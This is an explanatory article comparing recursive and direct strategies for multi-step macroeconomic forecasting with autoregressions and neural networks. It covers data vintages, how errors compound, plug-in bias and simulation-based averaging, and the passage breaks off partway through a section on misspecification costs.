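# Recursive and Direct Strategies for Multi-Step Macroeconomic Forecasting with Neural Networks

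## The forecasting task and the two choices it involves

Multi-step macroeconomic forecasting means predicting an economy-wide quantity, such as inflation, the unemployment rate or gross domestic product (GDP), more than one period ahead. Central banks use these forecasts to set interest rates, and firms, households and investors use them when they agree wages, take out loans or price bonds. Forecasting models range from regressions with a few coefficients to neural networks with millions.

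Suppose a forecaster has data up to this month and wants to predict inflation a year from now. The easiest model to fit predicts only next month, so the forecaster must choose how to reach month twelve. Under the *recursive strategy*, the forecaster runs the next-month model twelve times, feeding each forecast back in as though it were data. Under the *direct strategy*, the forecaster instead fits a model that predicts month twelve from today's data in one step. The second choice is what to predict. The model can output inflation itself, or the forecaster can first predict other variables, such as unemployment and the oil price, and compute inflation from them. The debate over the first choice is old, and *A Comparison of Direct and Iterated Multistep AR Methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2004) traces the case for direct forecasts back to at least 1961.

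### The data

A macroeconomic time series records one quantity at regular intervals. In the United States, the consumer price index (CPI) and the unemployment rate are published monthly, and GDP is published quarterly. Much of the research uses FRED-MD, a free database that McCracken and Ng (2015) assembled from 134 monthly series on output, jobs, housing, prices, interest rates and other topics, starting in January 1959.

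Macroeconomic datasets can be small even when they cover decades. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) forecasts CPI inflation from FRED-MD using 792 monthly observations, from January 1960 to December 2025. Quarterly datasets have even fewer observations. The forecasting exercise in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) uses 248 series over 252 quarters, from 1960 to 2022, so it has almost as many candidate predictors as dates.

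The numbers also change after publication. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) releases a first estimate of GDP 30 days after the quarter ends and a third estimate 60 days after that. The growth rate moved by an average of 0.52 percentage points between the two over 2000–2024 (BEA, 2026). After later revisions, the latest estimate differed from the first by an average of 1.2 points (BEA, 2023). A one-point revision in either direction is large for a model whose input is last quarter's growth. BEA regards the early updates as generally small, and they usually are for judging whether the economy is growing or shrinking. Economists call the data as they stood on a given date a *vintage*, and the St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page has monthly vintages going back to August 1999.

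Occasionally, a month's data are never collected. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could not collect survey prices in October 2025 because of a government shutdown, so most CPI series permanently lack a value for that month. *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that, for seasonal adjustment, BLS filled the gap with the geometric mean of the September and November values. The household survey behind the unemployment rate was not conducted either, and BLS ruled out collecting it retroactively. Anyone fitting a model that uses last month's value as an input must fill in the missing value.

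Then there are trends. Prices and output mostly rise, and a relation fitted while the price index stood below 100 may be a poor guide when it stands above 300. Forecasters therefore usually model changes instead of levels. Let $X_t$ be the logarithm of the price index in month $t$. Its first difference,

$$y_t = X_t - X_{t-1},$$

is approximately the monthly inflation rate, and it has much less of a trend. Some series need differencing twice, and for prices there is no agreement. Marcellino and colleagues model inflation in their main results and repeat the work with the change in inflation as a check. McCracken and Ng attach a suggested transformation to every series in FRED-MD. In their later paper on FRED-QD, the quarterly counterpart, McCracken and Ng report that the choice of transformation can contribute substantially to forecast accuracy, so this is more than housekeeping.

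### Three kinds of model

A *lag* is an earlier value of a series. The basic forecasting model, the *autoregression*, predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last $p$ values:

$$y_{t+1} = \alpha + \phi_1 y_t + \phi_2 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p+1} + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The forecaster chooses the intercept $\alpha$ and the weights $\phi_i$ that minimize the sum of squared errors on past data. The last term, $\varepsilon_{t+1}$, is the shock that is unpredictable from the lags. An autoregression with $p$ lags is called an AR($p$).

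A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function. Kock and Teräsvirta (2010), in *Forecasting with nonlinear time series models*, write the simplest version, with a single hidden layer, as

$$y_t = \beta_0' z_t + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \beta_j\, G(\gamma_j' z_t) + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $z_t$ is the list of inputs: a constant, lags of $y$, and any other variables the forecaster includes. Each of the $q$ hidden units takes its own weighted sum of the inputs, $\gamma_j' z_t$, and passes it through a bounded S-shaped function $G$, such as the logistic $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The output is a linear part plus a weighted sum of the hidden units. If the inputs are a constant and lags of $y$, setting $q=0$ reduces the network to the autoregression. With enough hidden units, there are weights that approximate almost any well-behaved function as closely as one likes, but a few hundred observations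 may not be enough to find them. A network with a constant, twelve lags and five hidden units has 83 parameters to estimate, compared with 13 for the AR(12).

A *recurrent network* keeps a vector of numbers, called the state, and updates it with each new observation. The forecast is a function of this state, which summarises the whole history so far, so the network has no fixed number of lags. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) explains recurrent networks to economists as state-space models whose equations can be nonlinear.

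### Reaching the horizon

The *horizon*, $h$, is the number of periods between the date a forecast is made, $T$, and the date it is for, $T+h$. The symbol $\hat y_{T+h|T}$ denotes a forecast of $y_{T+h}$ from data up to $T$.

For an autoregression the recursive strategy is

$$\hat y_{T+h|T} = \hat\alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \hat\phi_i\, \hat y_{T+h-i|T},$$

with the actual value in place of the forecast wherever there is one, that is, for every date up to $T$. The estimates $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\phi_i$ are the same at every step. The forecaster estimates once and then iterates.

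The direct strategy has a separate equation for each horizon:

$$y_{t+h} = f_h(z_t) + \varepsilon_{t+h}, \qquad \hat y_{T+h|T} = \hat f_h(z_T).$$

Everything on the right-hand side is observed data. The function $f_h$ can be a linear regression or a network, and it must be estimated separately for each $h$. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of the 2021 inflation surge, does this for horizons of one to twelve months. One of its models is a network with three hidden layers of 400 units each, so forecasting the full year requires twelve networks. Direct estimation also leaves fewer observations for training as $h$ increases, because the last usable input is $h$ periods before the sample ends. A network can also output forecasts for all horizons at once, which is called the joint strategy.

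An example with numbers makes the relation between the two clearer. Let $y_t$ be monthly inflation in percent, and let it follow an AR(1) with coefficient 0.8:

$$y_{t+1} = 0.04 + 0.8\,y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Inflation then averages $0.04/(1-0.8) = 0.2$ percent a month. Say it was 0.7 percent in the latest month. Recursive forecasts for the next three months are

$$0.04 + 0.8(0.7) = 0.60, \quad 0.04 + 0.8(0.60) = 0.52, \quad 0.04 + 0.8(0.52) = 0.456.$$

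The gap between inflation and its average shrinks by a fifth each month, so after three months $0.8^3 = 0.512$ of it is left.

A direct forecaster would instead regress inflation on a constant and its value three months earlier. With unlimited data from this process, the slope would be exactly 0.512 and the intercept 0.0976, so the forecast would again be $0.0976 + 0.512(0.7) = 0.456$. With a few hundred observations, the direct slope might be 0.45 or 0.56, while the recursive forecaster would cube the estimated one-month slope, and the two forecasts would differ. They would also differ, even with unlimited data, if inflation did not follow an AR(1).

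To forecast the price level, the recursive forecaster adds the growth forecasts to the last known level:

$$\hat X_{T+3|T} = X_T + \hat y_{T+1|T} + \hat y_{T+2|T} + \hat y_{T+3|T}.$$

The sum is 1.576 percent, which takes an index of 300 to about 304.8. The direct forecaster cannot compute this sum from the month-three forecast alone. Marcellino and colleagues instead regress the cumulative change, $X_{t+3} - X_t$, on today's data. In the example, that regression has a slope of $0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.952$ and an intercept of 0.2096, which again gives 1.576 percent.

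"Inflation a year ahead" can mean either the monthly rate in month twelve or the total rise in prices over the year, and results for one may not hold for the other. *Deep-π* (2026), a neural-network study of US inflation, evaluates its forecasts of inflation in the following month and of average inflation over the next twelve months.

### Predicting the target or something else first

An *auxiliary feature* is an economic variable other than the target that helps to forecast it. There are two ways to use one. The forecaster can put today's unemployment rate into a model for future inflation. Or the forecaster can predict the future unemployment rate and compute future inflation from that, which is a *two-stage forecast*. For inflation $\pi$, unemployment $u$ and the oil price $o$, it has the form

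$$\hat\pi_{T+12|T} = \hat g\big(\hat u_{T+12|T},\, \hat o_{T+12|T}\big),$$

where $\hat g$ is a relation between the three variables in the same month, fitted on past data. Either strategy can supply the two forecasts inside the brackets, so the choices combine in four ways.

| | Predict inflation outright | Predict features first |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | Fit next month's inflation to past inflation and run the model twelve times. | Fit next-month models of unemployment and the oil price, run each twelve times, and put the month-twelve values into $\hat g$. |
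| Direct | Regress inflation on inflation, unemployment and the oil price twelve months earlier. | Fit one model for unemployment twelve months ahead and another for the oil price, and put the two forecasts into $\hat g$. |

The bottom-left forecast uses auxiliary features but is not a two-stage forecast, because nobody has to predict them.

Two-stage forecasts are routine for GDP, where monthly indicators arrive long before the quarterly figure. Economists link the indicators to GDP with a *bridge equation*. In *Big Data Information and Nowcasting* (2021), a study of Turkey, the linear version predicts GDP growth as $\hat c + \hat\beta x$, where $x$ is the quarterly averages of the monthly indicators in the quarter of interest. Other versions replace the line with random forests and boosted trees. Some of those months may still lie in the future. In *Nowcasting the Portuguese GDP with Monthly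 Data* (2022), for example, two months of the economic sentiment survey are out at day 60 but only one of industrial production. The forecaster first fills in the missing months and then computes GDP, so any error in the filled-in months passes through the bridge equation into the GDP forecast.

If the forecaster assumes a path for the feature instead of predicting it ("suppose oil stays at \$80"), the result is a *conditional forecast*, which estimates what would happen if the feature followed that path. Its accuracy given the true oil price is weak evidence of its accuracy when the oil price is unknown.

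The two choices are not fully independent. Take a *vector autoregression* (VAR), in which every variable depends on the lags of all of them. Measure inflation and unemployment as deviations from their averages, and suppose that, shocks aside,

$$\pi_{t+1} = 0.8\,\pi_t - 0.1\,u_t, \qquad u_{t+1} = 0.9\,u_t.$$

If $\pi_T = 0.5$ and $u_T = 1$, the one-month-ahead forecasts are 0.30 for inflation and 0.90 for unemployment. The two-month-ahead inflation forecast uses both values and equals $0.8(0.30) - 0.1(0.90) = 0.15$. The three-month-ahead inflation forecast uses the two-month-ahead unemployment forecast, 0.81, and equals $0.8(0.15) - 0.1(0.81) = 0.039$. A forecaster who wants only inflation must therefore also forecast unemployment for the intermediate months. In a VAR with 126 variables, each step requires 126 forecasts.

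The direct strategy gives the same number without these intermediate steps. A regression of inflation on both variables three months earlier would, with unlimited data, have coefficients 0.512 and −0.217, and $0.512(0.5) - 0.217(1) = 0.039$. If a one-step model contains outside variables that are not known in advance, running it recursively therefore requires forecasting those features. A recursive VAR differs from the two-stage forecast in the table because unemployment enters with a lag and not through a same-month relation, but both depend on how well one can predict unemployment.

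### Keeping score

Researchers compare the methods on past data rather than wait years for new outcomes. In a *pseudo-out-of-sample test*, they pick a date, estimate the model using only data up to that date, make the forecast, and compare it with what happened. Then they move the date forward and repeat. To forecast the twelve months of 1985, for example, Marcellino and colleagues estimate and select their models using only data through December 1984. For most series, their first forecast date is January 1979 and their last is $h$ months before the end of 2002.

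The usual score is the *mean squared forecast error* (MSFE). With $P$ forecasts in all,

$$\text{MSFE} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_t \big(\hat y_{t+h|t} - y_{t+h}\big)^2.$$

The square root of the MSFE, the RMSFE, is in the units of the series. Because errors are squared, one miss of four points counts as much as sixteen misses of one point, and the errors from a single crisis can determine which method scores better. Researchers compare two methods by dividing one MSFE by the other. If this ratio, the *relative MSFE*, is below 1, the method in the numerator did better.

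*Financial-cycle ratios and medium-term predictions of GDP* (2021) reports that, for the level of US real GDP at the longest of three horizons, an autoregression had an RMSFE of 0.0621 with direct forecasts and 0.0561 with recursive ones. The ratio of the two is 1.11, which squared gives a relative MSFE of 1.23, so the same gap is 11 percent in RMSFE and 23 percent in MSFE. Relative errors also depend on the denominator. The study divides the errors of its direct models by those of the direct autoregression and the errors of its recursive models by those of the recursive autoregression, so a direct model and a recursive model that both score 0.95 are not equally accurate.

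The test is called "pseudo" because, if it uses today's revised data, the model gets cleaner inputs than any forecaster had at the time. *Deep-π* takes all its data from the September 2026 vintage and calls the exercise "quasi-real time". Carriero and colleagues point to a second leak, specific to large pretrained forecasting models, whose training data may already contain the outcomes that the test is supposed to hide. Their remedy is to train on simulated series and on the vintages available at each date.

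### The vocabulary

Economists mostly say *iterated* where machine-learning researchers say *recursive*. Chevillon (2005), in *Direct multi-step estimation and forecasting*, abbreviates the two strategies to IMS (iterated multi-step) and DMS (direct multi-step). Chevillon also warns that some authors use "direct estimation" to mean keeping the one-step model but choosing its coefficients to minimise the $h$-step errors. For an AR(1) without an intercept, this means choosing $\phi$ to minimise the sum of $(y_{t+h} - \phi^h y_t)^2$. The result is still a one-step model that has to be iterated.

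Marcellino and colleagues give *plug-in* as another name for iterated. The term is more useful in a narrower sense, for a forecast made by putting a point forecast into a model as if it were the true value. Kock and Teräsvirta call this the "naïve" method because it sets the future shocks to zero. Doing so doesn't distort the average forecast in a linear model, but it generally does in a neural network.

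Machine-learning papers use these terms inconsistently. *To See Far, Look Close* (2026) uses "Auto Regression" for the recursive strategy in general, including recurrent networks. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) distinguishes recursive, direct and joint strategies, but then calls nine models "direct" that output every step in a single pass, which is the joint strategy by its own definition. The most misleading use is in *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data*, where Łapiński and Ziółkowski (2025) describe DMS as retraining the model at each step on a sample extended with its own earlier forecasts. Because this feeds forecasts back in, the average improvement of 33 percent that they report for their "direct" method is not evidence for the direct strategy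 in Chevillon's sense.

In econometrics, "recursive" can also describe how a model is re-estimated as data accumulate, which is separate from whether its forecasts are fed back as inputs. West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, distinguish three ways of estimating a model during a pseudo-out-of-sample test. The *recursive* scheme uses all the data available at each date, the *rolling* scheme uses a window of constant length, and the *fixed* scheme estimates the model only once. The models in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) are "estimated recursively in an expanding-window framework", but that phrase doesn't specify how they produce twelve-month forecasts. Marcellino and colleagues, for example, estimate their direct regressions recursively.

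## How errors compound when forecasts are fed back into a model

The usual objection to the recursive strategy is that its errors compound. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* states that the strategy "accumulates errors geometrically with the horizon length". Geometric growth means growth by a constant factor at every step, so an error growing 10 percent a step would roughly triple in twelve steps. The paper doesn't test this claim, because none of the models in its 918 runs is recursive. Moreira (2026), in *The Granularity Paradox*, similarly claims that even a minor error in an AR(1) coefficient leads to "exponential divergence" over 365 daily steps. This is mathematically false whenever the fitted coefficient lies between −1 and 1.

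A recursive forecast can miss for three reasons. First, shocks hit the economy after the forecast is made. Second, the fitted model is wrong, and the recursion applies it at every step. Third, if the model is nonlinear, plug-in forecasts, which treat earlier forecasts as if they were observed values, are biased even when the model is correct. These errors grow at different rates, and shocks would cause errors even if forecasts were not fed back into the model.

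### Future shocks

Take an AR(1) measured in deviations from its average, $y_{t+1} = \phi y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, with independent shocks of variance $\sigma^2$. Substituting the equation into itself gives

$$y_{T+h} = \phi^h y_T + \varepsilon_{T+h} + \phi\,\varepsilon_{T+h-1} + \dots + \phi^{h-1}\varepsilon_{T+1}.$$

A forecaster who knows $\phi$ predicts $\phi^h y_T$ and misses by the shock terms. Their variances add up to

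$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^{2(h-1)}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\phi^{2h}}{1-\phi^2}.$$

With $\phi = 0.8$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the forecast error variance is 1 at one month, 1.64 at two, 2.48 at five and 2.76 at twelve. It never exceeds 2.78, the variance of the series. Even in a random walk, where $\phi = 1$, the forecast error variance is $h\sigma^2$, which grows linearly with the horizon $h$ rather than geometrically.

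Direct forecasts are subject to the same shocks. Chevillon reports Clements and Hendry's result that these accumulated shocks are the only part of the error the two strategies share. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, separate the error in the same way for stable linear systems with many variables. When the model has the right form, the expected squared error is a shock term, identical for every method, plus a term for the distance between the fitted and true coefficients.

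Forecast errors can grow with the horizon even without feedback, so their growth alone is not evidence of it. The models in the 918-run benchmark had larger errors at 24 hours than at 4, although none of them used its own forecasts as inputs. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, a recursive autoregression in the change of year-over-year US inflation had an RMSFE of 0.36 points at one month, 0.85 at three, 1.25 at six and 1.87 at twelve. A forecast of no change, which has no estimated coefficients, had almost the same errors: 0.40, 0.87, 1.27 and 1.86. The recursive model's errors also did not grow geometrically. If they had grown at a constant rate from 0.36 to 1.87, they would have been 0.49 at three months and 0.76 at six, well below the actual figures.

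### A wrong coefficient, applied at every step

Suppose the true coefficient is 0.80, the forecaster has estimated 0.85, and the series currently stands 1 point above its average. The forecast for $h$ steps ahead should be $0.80^h$ points above the average, but it is $0.85^h$ points above.

| Months ahead | True coefficient | Fitted coefficient | Gap | Sum of gaps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
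| 3 | 0.512 | 0.614 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.444 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.321 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.069 | 0.142 | 0.07 | 1.14 |
| 18 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.04 | 1.43 |

The gap more than doubles by month five and then fades. Each step does two things to it:

$$\text{gap}_{h+1} = 0.80 \times \text{gap}_h + 0.05 \times \hat y_{T+h|T}.$$

Each month, the old gap shrinks by a fifth, and the wrong coefficient adds a new error proportional to the forecast's current distance from the average. These new errors get smaller as the forecast returns to the average. For small coefficient errors, the gap is roughly $h\phi^{h-1}$ times the coefficient error, which peaks near $h = -1/\ln\phi$, or between four and five months for $\phi = 0.8$.

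Errors peak later and higher in more persistent series, which is the sound part of Moreira's argument. Suppose a daily series has a true coefficient of 0.99 and a fitted one of 0.995. The error grows fiftyfold, from 0.005 on the first day to 0.25 by day 138, which is serious, but it then falls to 0.135 by day 365 rather than diverging. Moreira's own measurements, on Portuguese public contracts for IT services, are also mixed. The error in the forecast total for the whole period was 26 percent for a no-change forecast with 12 monthly steps and 24 percent with 365 daily ones. A recurrent network did best on daily data, at 4 percent, though from a single random initialisation. Holt-Winters smoothing, which extrapolates a trend and a seasonal pattern, missed by 426 percent on daily data.

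An error in the estimated average persists as the forecast horizon lengthens. In the earlier inflation example, a forecaster who gets the coefficient of 0.8 right but estimates the intercept as 0.05 instead of 0.04 puts average monthly inflation at 0.25 percent instead of 0.2 percent. The forecast is 0.01 percentage points too high in the first month, and the error grows toward 0.05. An intercept error matters more when the coefficient is closer to one. At 0.98, the same 0.01 error eventually grows to 0.5. Magnus and Pesaran likewise found through exact calculations in the late 1980s that forecast errors can behave very differently once the model has an intercept, especially when the coefficient is near one.

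The error from a mismeasured starting value, by contrast, shrinks with each step. If a later revision shows that the latest figure was half a point too high, the recursive AR(1) forecast with $\phi=0.8$ is 0.4 points too high after one month and 0.03 points too high after twelve. The direct forecast has the same error because it starts from the same figure.

When the shocks are added to the coefficient error, the total error can fall as the horizon grows. *Exact and Approximate Multi-Period Mean-Square Forecast Errors For Dynamic Econometric Models* (Ericsson and Marquez, 1989) found that, for dynamics typical of econometric models, the MSFE of an estimated AR(1) often peaks between one and twelve periods ahead. If the true coefficient is 0.8 and the fitted one is 0.9, a plausible error with 50 observations, the MSFE averaged over starting values is 2.91 at ten months and 2.79 at twenty-four.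 It falls because by month ten the shock variance has almost stopped rising and the coefficient error's contribution is already shrinking.

### When the error does keep growing

The last column of the table matters for forecasts of a price level or GDP. If $y$ is monthly inflation, the gaps add up in the price-level forecast, which is 0.46 percent too high after five months and 1.14 percent too high after twelve, even though the monthly gap is shrinking by then. The sum approaches a limit of 1.67 percent. If the error were in average inflation, the sum would keep growing, because each further month would add about the same amount.

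Geometric growth occurs only when the fitted coefficient is above one. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.97 and the estimate is 1.02, again an error of 0.05. From a starting value of 1, the gap between the forecast and the true series is 0.57 after 12 months, 3.1 after 60 and 10.7 after 120. The true series returns to its average while the forecast moves further away from it. With more lags or variables, growth depends on the *roots* of the fitted model, the factors by which its components grow or shrink at each step. The forecast grows geometrically if any root is larger than one in absolute value.

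An estimated root can also be too large without exceeding one, and more data won't always correct it. Somalwar and colleagues construct a system with two hidden variables, both roots equal to 0.9, and let the forecaster observe only a noisy reading of one of them. A regression of each reading on the previous one has a slope of 0.99, however long the sample. That slope gives the best one-step forecast the latest reading allows, so the error at longer horizons comes entirely from applying it repeatedly. Twelve steps ahead, the best multiplier on the latest reading is 0.63, but repeated application gives 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.88. At 48 steps, the best multiplier is 0.04, and repeated application gives about 0.6.

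For a nonlinear model there is no single coefficient to raise to a power. *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026), an engineering paper on cement plants, has the general formula. The error at step $k$ is approximately

$$e_{T+k} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{k} J_{T+j}\Big)\,\varepsilon_{T+i},$$

where $\varepsilon_{T+i}$ is the one-step error made at step $i$ and $J_{T+j}$ is the slope of the fitted function at step $j$. The paper takes this to show amplification. But a product of slopes grows only if the slopes are mostly larger than one in size, and it shrinks if they are mostly smaller.

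One small network has both kinds of slope. Kock and Teräsvirta describe a simulation by Lundbergh and Teräsvirta that uses the process

$$y_t = -0.19 + \frac{0.38}{1+e^{-10 y_{t-1}}} + 0.9\,y_{t-1} + 0.4\,\varepsilon_t,$$

which amounts to a network with a linear part and one hidden unit. The series fluctuates around −1.9 or around 1.9 and occasionally crosses from one to the other. The slope is 1.85 at zero and about 0.9 near either resting point. Start at 0.10 and set the shocks to zero. If the starting value is wrong by 0.01, the error grows to 0.024 in three steps and is back to 0.010 after twelve. An error made in the middle of a transition grows while the transition lasts, and then fades.

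A network's bounded hidden units can't make recursive forecasts explode by themselves, but the linear part can if its roots are too large. Network forecasts of real economic series have exploded. Polynomials are worse because their output is unbounded. Kock and Teräsvirta warn that fitted polynomial autoregressions are generally explosive and useless for forecasting, except perhaps in the very short run.

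### Errors at successive steps are correlated

A forecast of the price level also needs a margin of error, and it is easy to get this wrong. Take $\phi = 0.5$ and shocks of variance 1, and suppose the forecaster knows the model exactly. The errors in the first two months are

$$e_1 = \varepsilon_{T+1}, \qquad e_2 = \varepsilon_{T+2} + 0.5\,\varepsilon_{T+1},$$

with variances 1 and 1.25. The error in the two-month total is $e_1 + e_2 = \varepsilon_{T+2} + 1.5\,\varepsilon_{T+1}$, which has variance $1 + 2.25 = 3.25$. Adding the two variances gives only 2.25. The missing 1 is twice the covariance between the errors, which exists because the first month's shock is still present in the second month.

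The shortfall gets worse with the horizon. For $h$ months the correct variance is

$$\sigma^2\sum_{j=1}^{h}\left(\frac{1-\phi^j}{1-\phi}\right)^2,$$

because a shock with $j$ months left to act, counting its own, adds $1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{j-1}$ times its size to the total. Over twelve months with $\phi = 0.5$ this is 41.3, whereas the sum of the separate variances is 15.6. An interval based on the smaller figure would have to be 63 percent wider to be right. With a negative $\phi$ the mistake goes the other way and the interval is too wide.

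*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* makes this mistake with its Bayesian VARs, which can pull the coefficients towards values chosen beforehand, and its dynamic factor model, which summarises many series in a few common factors. Both model families predict changes in inflation and add them to the latest inflation rate. The paper sums the variances of the individual steps "under the standard assumption that forecast errors at each step are independent". That assumption holds for successive one-step forecasts from a correct model, each made after the previous outcome is known, but generally not for forecasts one, two and three months ahead made on the same day.

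The Bayesian VARs in the study produced ranges that were too narrow. For the United States they were too narrow even at one month, where there is nothing to sum, so the independence assumption can't be the whole explanation. The factor model is more suggestive because, over the full US sample, its one-month ranges were about right and its longer ones too narrow, as one would expect if the errors were positively correlated. The financial crisis and the pandemic could have produced the same pattern, and the paper doesn't separate the two explanations. For its no-change forecast, the paper takes the variance at each horizon from past errors at that horizon, which is safer because those errors already include any correlation between steps.

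### Plugging a point forecast into a curve

Plug-in forecasts work in a linear model because positive and negative shocks cancel out on average. In a nonlinear model they need not. Kock and Teräsvirta work through the case of a target that depends on the square of another variable. A simplified version is

$$y_t = x_{t-1}^2 + \varepsilon_t, \qquad x_t = 0.8\,x_{t-1} + \eta_t,$$

where both shocks average zero and $\eta_t$ has variance 1. Today $x_T = 1$, and the forecaster wants $y$ two months ahead, which depends on next month's $x$.

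The plug-in forecast first predicts $x_{T+1}$ as 0.8 and then squares it, which gives 0.64. But next month's $x$ will be $0.8 + \eta_{T+1}$, and the average of its square is

$$E\big[(0.8+\eta_{T+1})^2\big] = 0.64 + 1.6\,E[\eta_{T+1}] + E[\eta_{T+1}^2] = 0.64 + 0 + 1 = 1.64.$$

So the plug-in forecast is too low by 1, the variance of the shock, even though both equations are exactly right. At longer horizons the bias equals the variance of the error that shocks cause in the $x$ forecast. This variance rises towards 2.78, so the bias does not fade as the gap from a wrong coefficient does. When $x$ is forecast twelve steps ahead, the plug-in forecast of $y$ has fallen to 0.005, while the correct forecast is 2.77.

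For a smooth function $g$, the correct forecast minus the plug-in forecast is roughly half the second derivative of $g$ times the variance of its input. An S-shaped unit in a neural network curves upwards at low inputs and downwards at high inputs, so its plug-in output is too low in the first region and too high in the second. For example, if the input to a logistic unit is normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 2.78, the plug-in output is 0.88 but the true average is 0.80.

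The bias can also shift the whole forecast path away from the average outcome. In the two-regime process above, the plug-in path from 0.10 rises to 1.33 after twelve steps and continues towards 1.9. Actual paths receive shocks with a standard deviation of 0.4, and many of them cross zero early and move towards −1.9, which pulls the average outcome well below the plug-in forecast.

Better estimation does not remove this bias. *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* (2023) points out that iterating the one-step forecast fails to give the best squared-error forecast even when the forecaster knows the parameters. *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap* (2023) gives the exception that iteration is optimal under squared error when the function is linear. For average absolute error, the best forecast is the median, which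 iteration can miss even in a linear autoregression.

The direct strategy avoids the plug-in step. In the example, the best forecast of $y_{T+2}$ from today's $x$ is $1 + 0.64\,x_T^2$. With enough data, a regression on a constant and $x_T^2$ would recover this forecast, but a regression on $x_T$ alone would not. Kock and Teräsvirta note that forecasters often choose a linear function for the direct model, which avoids the plug-in bias but can introduce misspecification.

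### Averaging over possible futures

A recursive forecaster can remove the plug-in bias by averaging the model's output over possible shocks instead of setting them to zero. Kock and Teräsvirta describe three ways to do this.

*Numerical integration* computes the average from the probability density $f$ of the shock:

$$\hat y_{T+2|T} = \int g(0.8\,x_T + \eta)\,f(\eta)\,d\eta.$$

In practice the forecaster evaluates $g$ at a few values of the shock and takes a weighted average. For a normal shock with variance 1, a standard choice is $-1.732$, $0$ and $1.732$, with weights $1/6$, $2/3$ and $1/6$. The resulting values of $x$ are $-0.932$, $0.8$ and $2.532$, their squares are 0.869, 0.64 and 6.411, and the weighted average is 1.64. Three points are enough here because the function is a square, but a more sharply curved function needs more. The calculation becomes harder as the horizon grows.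 A forecast three steps ahead involves two unknown shocks and a double integral. A forecast twelve steps ahead involves eleven shocks, and a grid with only three values for each has 177,147 combinations.

*Monte Carlo* simulation replaces the grid with random draws. For a network that predicts a series from its own lags, it works as follows.

1. Compute the one-step forecast from the observed data.
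2. Draw a random shock from the assumed distribution and add it.
3. Feed the sum back into the network as next month's value, compute the following month, and add a new shock.
4. Continue to month $h$ and record the value there.
5. Repeat the whole path many times and average the recorded values.

Averaging after each step and feeding the average back would bring back the plug-in bias, since the network would again receive a single number instead of a range of values. The recorded values also show the spread of outcomes, and adding up the months within each simulated path gives the right variance for a price level, including the correlation between steps. However, simulation adds random noise to the answer. In the squared example, the standard error of the average is 0.21 with 100 draws and 0.02 with 10,000.

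The *bootstrap* follows the same steps but draws its shocks at random, with replacement, from the model's past residuals, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume a normal or any other distribution. Suppose the only residuals are −1.2, −0.3, 0.4 and 1.1. Adding each to 0.8 and squaring gives 0.16, 0.25, 1.44 and 3.61, with an average of 1.365. This is below 1.64 because these four residuals have a variance of 0.725 rather than 1, so the bootstrap's accuracy depends on how well the residuals represent the true shocks. For a forecast that needs two shocks, Kock and Teräsvirta recommend drawing pairs of consecutive residuals, which preserves any dependence between one month's shock and the next. They prefer Monte Carlo if the forecaster knows the distribution of the shocks and the bootstrap otherwise.

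All three methods average over the shocks of the fitted model, so they leave its estimation error and misspecification in place. Ben Taieb and Atiya have analysed how these errors divide into bias and variance under each strategy. Lundbergh and Teräsvirta's simulation shows how much estimation error alone can reduce accuracy. They generated a million observations from the two-regime process, selected the 6,282 that fell in a rapid transition, and forecast up to 20 periods ahead from each, using the 1,000 observations that ended there. They compared the nonlinear model with a linear autoregression in first differences, which has the wrong form for this process. The nonlinear model was more accurate when it used the true parameters, but with estimated parameters it lost its advantage beyond 13 periods, even though 1,000 observations is more than FRED-MD has for any monthly series.

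## Why neither strategy always wins

Econometric theory has tended to favour the direct strategy. As Marcellino and colleagues describe it, the case has two premises:

1. Every forecasting model is misspecified. Four lags of inflation are unlikely to capture everything in its past that helps to predict it.
2. In large samples, if the model is misspecified, the MSFE of a direct forecast cannot exceed that of a recursive forecast that uses the same linear lags.

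The forecaster should therefore go direct.

The second premise is a theorem with a short proof. Leave out the intercept and iterate an AR(2) two steps. The forecast is

$$(\phi_1^2+\phi_2)\,y_T + \phi_1\phi_2\,y_{T-1},$$

a weighted sum of the same two lags that the direct regression uses. With unlimited data, the direct regression finds the weights with the lowest two-step MSFE, so the recursive weights can at best tie with them. Few forecasters would dispute the first premise either. The weak point is "in large samples". Macroeconomic samples are short, and the direct regression usually estimates its weights less precisely. The conclusion therefore depends on two quantities, the cost of misspecification and the cost of the extra noise.

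### The cost of misspecification

Suppose each month's value is the sum of that month's shock and the previous month's, $y_t = \varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_{t-1}$, which is a *moving average*. Neighbouring months share a shock, so the correlation between them (the first autocorrelation, $\rho_1$) is 0.5. Months two apart share no shock, so $\rho_2 = 0$ and this month's value doesn't help forecast the value two months ahead.

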